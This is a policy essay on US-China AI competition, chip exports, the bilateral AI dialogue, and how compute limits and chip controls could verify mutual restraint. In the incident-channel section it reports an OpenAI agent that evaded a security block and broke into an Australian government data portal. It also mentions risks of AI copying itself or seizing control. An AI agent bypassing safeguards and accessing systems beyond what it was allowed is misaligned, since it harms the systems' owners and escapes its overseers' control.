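Trump softened his language slightly in November. At a summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology but said "we have to watch it". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed, though not in writing, that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI.

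### How the race story spread

An article in Transformer, drawing on the paper *When the chips are down* (April 2026) by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the story of an AGI race with China largely to people who profit from it. For example, in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended an American Manhattan Project for AGI.

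People have used the race story to argue for many things. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that limits on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests said it would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the AI Action Plan, including in support of looser copyright rules. Palantir and Wang's Scale AI used the Chinese threat to argue for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," said Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, a critic of the race story.

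This shows that the companies had a motive and spread the story, but not that they invented it or that it is false. They also drew opposite conclusions from it. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales so that America stays ahead, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

Researchers who feared AGI, as well as salesmen, helped persuade officials in Washington that the first country to build it would dominate. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind Biden's chip controls, had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded RAND and other groups that appear to have influenced the administration. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also the main funder of Transformer, which says so in the article.

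Officials defend the race by arguing that the competition is real. David Sacks said that DeepSeek's success showed how close the race was and that Trump had been right to remove rules that China might not copy. Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard, and he told a journalist that it would be "game over" if America didn't win. DeepSeek is good evidence that China can build excellent models, but most of these officials don't distinguish that from the question of whether Beijing is trying to build AGI first.

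### Selling chips to the rival

The Biden administration began restricting chip sales to China in October 2022, partly out of fear that a year's lead in AGI would decide who ruled the world. Trump's advisers took a different view. David Sacks reasoned that if AGI wasn't imminent, it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a stronger reason to make its own.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would deny export licenses for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not Nvidia's newest, and began to consider applications case by case. According to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), by 11 May the department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips, about a quarter of the number requested, to companies with Chinese ties. Of these, 272,000 were for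 Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to China's military.

Approval does not guarantee that the chips are delivered. Nvidia described its shipments as limited, and *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, puts the latest quarter's sales of this family of chips to China at $2.4 billion.

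The policy became the subject of a public quarrel in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia in a scandal over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from advanced chips, which Chinese firms use remotely. The next day Bessent accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia's best chips from China (PBS News, *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips*, 2026). Croucher (2026), in *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"*, says Bessent's camp wants to reserve advanced technology for the United States as far as possible.

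The Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access on 17 November, and Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China. But Bessent, the cabinet's leading critic of leaks, was content to let China buy hundreds of thousands of powerful chips under licence. On 20 November he said he didn't expect the H200 policy itself to change, according to International Business Times Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

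*The Jensen Huang Panic*, a column in the Hindustan Times, defends the old arrangement. It argues that remote access was a deliberate trade-off, because it drew Chinese customers away from Chinese chipmakers and may have let the United States monitor those customers.

The record fits the administration's talk of selling American technology to the world much better than it fits a race to AGI. It could also reflect lobbying or confusion, since the government tightened the rules in response to a scandal. Either way, the government has not acted as if it believed that whoever reaches AGI first wins everything.

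### How large a lead would be enough

On a visit to Washington, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, repeatedly heard that stricter controls on China would make Americans more comfortable with slowing down. She writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026) that nobody could tell her how far ahead would be far enough. Tests had consistently shown Chinese models behind for the past year, yet people kept saying that China was catching up. She thinks the obstacle is fear rather than evidence, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against any limit on speed. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who both want America to have a lead so that it can be careful.

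ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, also from December, estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans closely. The Chinese laboratories learn from American models, published methods and stolen secrets. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese companies would also have to wait for some of the material they learn from. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

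If these estimates are right, the United States could slow down somewhat without an agreement. They support a permanent halt less strongly, because a follower still advances without a leader, though more slowly.

### Who accepts which premises

The argument's five premises concern, in order, the chance of losing control, how bad that would be, the effect of racing, each state's preference for mutual restraint, and verification. Few of the people in the table have addressed the premises one by one, so the last column is an inference from their positions.

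| Author | Date | Position | Premise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger and Allison | October 2023 | Seek limits with China | 4: no great power would forgo the technology |
| Biden and Sullivan | October 2024 | Keep a general lead, with safety testing | 3: a state can race and be careful |
| U.S.-China commission | November 2024 | Race to AGI | 1: it treats AGI as something a state can acquire and use |
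| Mitre and Predd | February 2025 | Prepare for several dangers at once | None outright |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | March 2025 | Deter a rival's bid | 5: sabotage is more practical than a treaty |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Keep a general lead | 1: its authors mostly doubted that such AI was near |
| Fearon | September 2025 | Doubt that AGI overturns nuclear deterrence | 1: he discounts the threat from superintelligence |
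| Vaynman and Volpe | September 2025 | Seek standards for military AI | 5: inspections would reveal too much |
| Ferguson | June 2026 | Seek limits with China | None outright, but he does not ask either state to forgo AGI |
| Clayton | October 2026 | Stay first | 4: being second is the greater risk |
| Ansari | November 2026 | Ban superintelligence | None stated |

Ferguson comes closest to the self-defeat argument, saying that the race is against America's interests and could lead to war. Schmidt and his co-authors accept the narrower claim that a crash programme defeats itself by inviting sabotage. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, accepts that racing leads to accidents and war, and wants common standards that each side can verify. Ansari accepts the danger and wants a ban, but she did not make her call for one conditional on what China does.

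The danger of war has persuaded more people in the American national security community than the danger of losing control of AI has. This is probably because war resembles the threats they have spent their careers studying, and they can accept that danger without deciding whether AI will ever act against human instructions.

Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that not being first would increase the risks, "particularly from our adversaries". This is a good answer to anyone who wants the United States to stop alone. Katzke and Futerman ask whether it should stop if China does too, and Clayton's task force can take up that question in its report, due around the beginning of February 2027.

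## China's stance and the talks between the two governments

Premise 4 has to hold for China as well as for the United States. If China wanted to dominate others with superintelligence, no assurance from the United States would make it hold back. If China would build superintelligence only because it feared an American one, an agreement could work. China may also not be trying to build superintelligence at all, in which case the United States would be racing alone and might prompt China to start.

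In the earlier example of a trust dilemma, a state had to be about 44% sure that its rival would hold back. Nobody can measure Beijing's intentions that precisely, but China's plans, spending and companies offer some evidence.

### Plans and money

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its main long-range plan for AI in July 2017. The plan's goal was for China to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The plan set no date for AGI.

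In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo told officials to take the development of 通用人工智能 seriously and to guard against its risks. Translators often render the phrase as "artificial general intelligence", but Chinese officials also use it for general-purpose AI such as chatbots. A month later, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote 通用人工智能, covering computing power, training data, large models, and uses in hospitals, banks, government offices and self-driving cars. The term appears often in Chinese documents, but many of those mentions refer to products that already exist.

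The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 mainly aims to get people to use AI. Its targets for adoption of smart devices and AI agents are more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Xi had told the Politburo that April to focus on applications.

In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. The same month, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. This comparison understates the Chinese effort. Beijing had put 344 billion yuan into a chip fund the year before, and the state-owned Bank of China promised a trillion yuan of finance for the AI industry over five years, though neither was a programme to build AGI.

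Chinese companies have also been slow to buy the powerful American chips that Washington allows them to buy. Bessent said on 20 November that there had been a "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 because China was trying to build its own chips, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that thought a year's lead in AGI would decide everything would presumably want every chip it could get. But Bessent was defending his own policy, and Chinese companies had been renting better chips abroad.

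### What the companies want

Several Chinese companies say openly that they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 暗涌Waves in July 2024 that the company's goal was AGI, which might take two, five or ten years. He said his problem was the American ban on selling advanced chips to China, and had never been money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was a certainty and only a starting point toward the final goal, a superintelligence that could improve itself. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than six times the size of the national AI fund.

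China has also spent public money on AGI research. Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020, runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. In 2023, as a member of China's top political advisory body, Zhu urged the government to treat AGI as the modern equivalent of "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. His proposal is the closest Chinese counterpart to the American commission's Manhattan Project proposal, and the government does not appear to have adopted it.

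Zhu doubts that large language models will lead to AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have argued that Americans pay too much attention to these models and miss China's other routes to AGI, including brain-inspired systems and systems that learn by acting in the physical world. If they are right, China's shortage of giant data centres is weaker evidence than it seems that the country is not racing to AGI.

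### Whose race it is

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped trace how the race story spread in Washington, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence China is racing to AGI or superintelligence, and that Americans have largely imagined their competitor. Paul Triolo, who analyses Chinese technology policy, wrote with Alvin Wang Graylin in January 2025 that neither country could win an AI arms race.

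China's official plans support the view that it is not racing to AGI, but Liang's and Wu's ambitions fit that view less well. People who think China is racing can also point to how close its laboratories are to the American frontier.

The two readings are easier to reconcile by comparison with the United States, where companies were trying to build AGI in 2025 while the government doubted that it was near. China seems to be in much the same position, with less computing power.

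Beijing has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to start. Beijing could use the same power to make its AI companies keep a promise of restraint, or to order them into a crash programme.

The evidence is consistent with Chinese companies pursuing AGI while their government has not decided to race for it. It is a much weaker guide to what China will do next year. A big Chinese effort could still start late, as Aschenbrenner expects, and a secret programme would not appear in published plans. Ó hÉigeartaigh's reading is therefore a good reason for Washington to avoid provoking such an effort, but it does not show that there will never be one.

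### Chinese warnings about control

Chinese officials have written about loss of control in some detail. In September 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a framework for governing AI. Its list of risks included AI systems that acquire outside resources, copy themselves and compete with people for control. A second version a year later made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In the April 2025 Politburo session, Xi called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

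Some of China's best-known computer scientists go further. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, joined Bengio and other researchers in Beijing to propose red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In October 2025 Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support.

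Chinese state television has aired the case for restraint out of self-interest. CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), broadcast after the September summit, included Geoffrey Hinton's remark that Washington and Moscow could work together to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country wants AI to take over. The report also dwelt on OpenAI's accidents, which a Chinese state broadcaster has other reasons to publicize.

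When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His statement is compatible with premise 1, but a government that believed it could control a superintelligence could say the same and then build one.

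Beijing also has tactical reasons to talk about safety. The country that is behind gains most from a pause, and Chinese officials would like the United Nations, where China has many supporters, to play the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Its statements to foreigners are therefore weak evidence that it is concerned about safety. The standards committee and the Politburo were addressing mainly Chinese officials and companies, so their statements are harder to dismiss as diplomacy.

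### From Geneva to Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the two sides' different approaches to such talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led for Beijing, with support from the technical ministries. It treated AI somewhat as it had treated climate change, seeing it as a subject that could steady the whole relationship. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for Washington and treated AI as a security problem. In Geneva the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two governments held no second round while Biden was president.

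In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The promise in the Lima statement was easy to make because neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. Each would probably have kept it whatever the other did. Of the games described earlier, this is harmony, whereas restraint on superintelligence is at best a trust dilemma. The statement shows that the two presidents could express a shared fear about AI, but not that either government would give up something it wanted because the other had promised to do the same.

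### The September summit

Trump and Xi agreed to reopen the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, then set up the dialogue during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China's commerce ministry says they also held its first session (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Xi arrived in Washington that week, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. Both texts appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026):

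| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

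The two governments' accounts differ mainly on the name. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. On 29 September Trump ordered his government to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The Super Intelligence Dialogue is therefore about AI of every kind. If the two governments ever wanted to ban superintelligence in the usual sense, American officials would need another word for it.

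In neither text does either government promise to limit anything. The leaders agreed to exchange views and to tell each other about incidents.

Who runs the dialogue may matter more than its name. Bessent and He are their presidents' chief trade negotiators, so they have far more influence than the officials who met in Geneva. But putting them in charge ties AI safety to tariffs and chips. Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule that limits Chinese access to rented American chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Beijing objected to the rule the same week the presidents met in Shenzhen.

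Both sides may also misread why the other wants to talk. Before the summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). Chinese leaders who believed this would have little reason to make concessions.

### Shenzhen, and the talks due in November

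On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He added that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump told NBC that they both favored at least some minimal limits on AI. When the interviewer asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

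The unwritten understanding that Bessent announced afterwards, that people must take part in military decisions, is broader than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons but vaguer. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions" in the same sentence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He thinks commanders on both sides will lean on a machine's recommendations in wartime unless the limits are clear.

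A case that CNN reported in September shows that having a human in the loop may guarantee little. In CCTV's retelling, American forces were preparing to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. An officer rechecked the report and found that the analyst had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The officer caught the mistake, but the analyst, also a human in the loop, had passed it on.

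The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that both governments had confirmed the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November. Neither government seems to have published an account of it, so it is unclear whether the session took place or whether officials exchanged testing methods, as Bessent had hoped.

### What an incident channel can do

Even the channel's existence is uncertain. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, said after the September summit that he understood it was already operating, but in November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

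Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, compared the idea of an AI channel between Washington and Beijing to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, which was really a teletype link. Washington and Moscow used that link during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to explain what their fleets in the Mediterranean were doing. If runaway American agents got into Chinese computers, Washington could use an AI channel to tell Beijing that the agents weren't part of an attack, and perhaps how to stop them.

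A channel between the two governments only works if Washington knows about an incident, so it depends on how quickly companies report. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was collecting health data got around a security block and broke into the data portal of an Australian government institute. According to CCTV, OpenAI did not notice until August and did not tell Australia until 10 September. Had the agent broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing might have spent the summer investigating it as an American attack while the US government knew nothing about it.

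A warning sent through such a channel helps only if the other government answers and believes it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that had launched a cyberattack on purpose could use the channel to blame a runaway AI agent, so a warning would be more credible if it came with evidence the other side could check.

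Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments should build a habit of talking before they need it. Triolo hopes they will go further and set up a crisis mechanism in which they define red lines on cyberattacks, biological weapons, military escalation by autonomous systems and the theft of models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that this is too ambitious for the next phase. It recommends regular meetings between technical experts and no trading of concessions.

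Mutual restraint is that kind of bargain. The dialogue could still help the two governments work toward one, because experts who compared test results would learn how seriously the other side took the danger. But they would also learn something about how capable the other side's systems were, and in some of the race models that knowledge leads competitors in a close race to take more risks.

For now, the leaders talk about both safety and winning. On 20 November, Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump announced joint guardrails with China and then repeated his slogan about winning (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). In September, Bessent had said that the companies could slow down whenever they liked (信報, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). That leaves the pace to firms that say they can't risk slowing down alone.

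The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, so a new tariff war could end it before the two sides agree on what counts as an incident.

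## What mutual restraint would require

If the American and Chinese governments both came to prefer mutual restraint to a race, each would still need a way to check that the other was holding back. States have seldom managed this for any weapon. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that the world spent $2.7 trillion on armed forces in 2016. Rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less if they cut back together, but they rarely do.

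Coe and Vaynman think that fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why states reject arms control, can't be the only reason, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors look wherever they liked. States refuse because inspectors learn more than they need to. Someone who searches a base for banned missiles also finds out how to attack the base.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Without those inspections, nobody could be sure the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure Germany stayed weaker. The great powers did agree to limit their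 largest warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

### How much inspection is enough

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one that could arm in secret and one that watches it. An agreement is possible only if the watcher has a good enough chance of catching cheating and the watched state doesn't have to reveal so much that the watcher would rather attack than keep the agreement. If catching cheating takes more openness than the watched state can safely allow, the two can't reach an agreement, even though both would gain from one.

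The faster a secret weapons project could succeed, the more likely inspectors must be to detect it each month for an agreement to hold. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agreement leaves a state 20 points better off than it would be without one. A secret project would make it 1 point worse off each month and have a 10% monthly chance of success, which would leave it 100 points better off than having no agreement. Discovery would end the agreement. The state will then comply only if inspectors have at least a 39% chance each month of spotting a project that hasn't yet succeeded. If the monthly chance of success were 20% and nothing else changed, they would need a 94% chance.

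This puts numbers on Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout, but the model also supports a partial answer to it. If inspections exposed no other secrets, an agreement would always be possible, no matter how valuable the forbidden weapon was or how slowly the other side responded. A state that immediately catches its rival cheating is no worse off than it would have been without an agreement, and both have saved money in the meantime.

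The answer holds only if complying with the agreement doesn't weaken a state's ability to restart. A government that let its research teams break up while its rival quietly kept its own together would start the new race behind.

Some stages of making a weapon are also easier to watch than others. Coe and Vaynman note that the plants that produce fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear bomb, are large, few and slow. Turning the material into a bomb takes little space and looks like ordinary explosives testing. In AI, chips and data centres correspond to the plants, and training methods correspond to the bomb-making stage. Most proposals for restraint therefore concentrate on chips.

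### Two tests for a technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and how deeply armies and economies have come to depend on each one. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they will see more secrets if armies and economies depend heavily on the technology.

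Long-range rockets show how much the first question matters. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces, but Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted inspections, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos and the space rockets stood on well-known launch pads. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

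Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the army, so an inspector learns little about anything else. That is why most countries could accept inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, and failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviets kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. By the 1980s, ordinary armies and businesses also used satellites. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies like this, whose military and civilian uses are both hard to tell apart and widespread.

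They conclude that attempts to control AI will meet "insurmountable challenges". This is an extrapolation, since their 24 cases exclude technologies that only make other weapons work better, such as electricity, and AI has a good deal in common with those. They were also writing about military AI in general, which Katzke and Futerman agree nobody could control. Katzke and Futerman claim only that a superintelligence project would be easy to recognise and that no army or economy yet depends on one.

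### The tests applied in 2026

The first claim holds for a government that tries to build a superintelligence by training a model far larger than any before it, because satellites would show the data centre being built.

Other methods would be harder to notice, since companies can shift the same chips between training and answering customers' questions. Part of the training now consists of having a model attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding its successes, which from outside looks much like customers using the model. A few thousand AI agents working on a better training method would draw power just as they would if they were writing accounting software.

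The second claim is true of a finished superintelligence, which armed forces and banks could do without. But inspectors would have to visit the laboratories and data centres that might produce one, and armed forces already use models from the companies that might build it. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic quarrelled over what the Pentagon could do with Anthropic's models. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training clusters away from the computers that run military AI, and consider this a minor effort. It would be minor for new buildings, but harder for a company that rents space in data centres across the country.

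A superintelligence project in 2026 therefore resembles a nuclear plant more than a rocket in its silo. Outsiders can find the site, but they can't tell what is happening there without some access, and the site is less isolated than a nuclear plant. This puts it close to the dead zone. The best hope is to limit what inspectors need to see. Aguirre thinks inspectors could count how much computing the chips had done without looking at the data or the models.

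### Aguirre's limits, step by step

Aguirre would limit the computation used to train or run AI systems. Nobody could use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. By his rough conversion, about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the speed limit, and a cluster running at that speed would use up the training allowance in just under four months. When he proposed these limits in March 2025, no system had used as many as 10²⁷ operations in training.

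He would count everything that fed into the result. The total for a model trained on another model's outputs would include the other model's total, so distillation would not get around the limit. But a developer would not have to count trial models that people examined and threw away, so a laboratory could run any number of small experiments in search of better training methods without approaching the limit.

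His example has four stages:

1. The American government asks every company that operates in the United States, or uses chips made there, to stop new training runs that might exceed the limit. It opens talks with other countries and warns that it may lift the pause if they don't take similar steps.
2. Within about a year, Washington requires companies to register every training run above 10²⁵ operations. Chipmakers have to build in controls, so that any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second needs regular permission from a remote "governor".
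3. The United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members restrict sales of advanced chips to countries that stay out.
4. The chips report directly to the agency as well as to their owners. Members write the agreed limits into law, and the agency can lower them as training methods improve, or raise them if that proves safe.

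Aguirre wants these limits to stop superintelligence, and doubts that they would stop AGI unless they were much lower. He would deal with AGI mainly through national law. Anyone who built a highly capable, general and autonomous system would have to pay for the harm it did, even if they had not been careless, and executives guilty of gross negligence could be personally liable. He hopes that companies would then wait to build such a system until they could control it. The threat of lawsuits would do little to deter a government's own project, so on AGI the plan relies heavily on each state's willingness to regulate itself.

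### A stricter draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its limit on training is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's, and it also restricts some research.

| | Aguirre | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What members ban | Training above 10²⁷ operations; running a system above 10²⁰ a second | Training above 10²⁴ operations; research that leads towards superintelligence or would undermine the agreement |
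| What they watch | Training above 10²⁵ operations; clusters above 10¹⁸ a second | Training above 10²² operations; AI chips, kept in monitored facilities |
| Who checks | National regulators, then an international agency | Inspectors with continuing access to the chips, helped by intelligence agencies and whistleblowers |
| Who enforces | Each member, under its own law, plus export controls | Members, through export controls and, as a last resort, force |

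A government that cheated on Aguirre's limit would start from models about as large as the biggest of early 2025. MIRI's draft sets a lower limit, so a government that cheated would have much further to go to reach the systems the other members fear, and they would have longer to notice. But companies could not train new models on anything like the scale they do now, which would make it much harder to persuade either government to accept the draft.

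Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had earlier drafted a moratorium with a single limit on computing, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Miotti later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, whose plan would put all frontier AI development under one international body. Aguirre supports that plan as well as his own, but thinks it would need even more political will.

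### What each method can detect

Katzke and Futerman expect several methods to make up for one another's gaps.

| Method | What it can detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | New data centres, cooling equipment, sudden rises in electricity use | What the computers are doing; small or well-hidden sites |
| Chip tracking | Where new chips go, and whether any disappear | Chips sold before tracking began; chips from factories outside the system |
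| Controls built into chips | A chip's location, its connections and how much computing it has done | Older chips, and chips whose owners have defeated the controls |
| Inspectors | Whether a site is training a new model or running an old one | Sites they don't know about |
| Whistleblowers | Secret research and false records | Projects whose staff are loyal or frightened |

The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so monitoring power use is a good way to find them. Advanced chips can be tracked because TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only ASML sells.

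The controls on chips are the least familiar part. Each AI chip could hold a secret key for signing messages. A monitoring station would send the chip a message and time the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometres. A chip in Beijing could not appear to be in Singapore unless somebody had extracted its key. Aguirre also proposes chips that connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster, and that stop working when their permission expires.

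He compares this to phone companies locking stolen phones, and says that today's AI chips already contain the hardware for a first version. Unlike a phone's lock, though, a chip's controls might have to withstand an intelligence service that had the chip in its own laboratory for years. MIRI's draft doesn't rely on the controls at first. It gives inspectors physical access to the chips, and physical inspection is harder to fool and reveals more.

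Whistleblowers would probably be more useful in the United States, where they can go to a newspaper, than in China. An agreement that relied on them would be more likely to expose American cheating than Chinese cheating, so Washington would want stronger inspections.

Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help monitor arms agreements. It would come too late to monitor an agreement not to build AGI, but today's AI could search satellite images and shipping records.

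### When training gets cheaper

A limit on computing weakens as researchers learn to get the same results with less of it. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computing needed to reach a given score in recognising images fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, a slightly faster rate. If the slower rate continued for five years, 10²⁵ operations would achieve roughly what 10²⁷ achieve today. Under Aguirre's scheme, a run of 10²⁵ operations only has to be registered.

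Chips are also getting cheaper, and Aguirre estimates that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year. If both trends held for five years, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $170,000, which a great many people could afford.

Members could lower the limit as methods improved. Miotti and Wasil want them to meet at least once a year in Geneva to review it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, finds that they generally expect to need such revisions. But each cut would forbid something members had been doing legally, and as chips became more powerful the rules would apply to smaller and smaller clusters, eventually perhaps to single chips. Inspectors would then have to visit universities and small businesses as well as a few giant data centres, the same problem that makes biological weapons so hard to control.

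MIRI's draft would restrict research in order to slow improvements in AI. Research restrictions are the hardest part of any scheme to check, because a few people with a modest number of chips can have a good idea without any change that outsiders could see. Inspectors would have to read the researchers' notes and code, which companies and governments most want to keep secret.

### Breakout from a stock of chips

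Even if nobody cheated in secret, a government could expel the inspectors and use the chips it already had. If Beijing gathered about 880,000 chips, the number Washington had approved for companies with Chinese ties by May 2026, and ran them together at full speed, it would pass Aguirre's training limit in about 13 days. American companies own far more chips and could pass it sooner.

Real clusters run well below full speed, and passing the limit would not necessarily produce a superintelligence. Nobody knows how many operations building one would take. If it took a hundred times the limit, the same chips would need more than three and a half years, and the other side would have time to respond. If existing methods were already nearly good enough, the other side might have only weeks.

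Two measures would give members a longer warning of a breakout. Members could keep their chips at a limited number of agreed sites, as MIRI's draft proposes, so that moving them would be a warning sign. Or the chips could require a new permission every few days, so that they would stop working soon after the inspectors left. Members could also keep their chip stocks roughly equal, which would make a breakout less likely to give anyone an advantage, though it would not prevent one. Equal stocks would be a large concession for the United States, whose main advantage is its lead over China in computing power.

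### Outsiders and existing models

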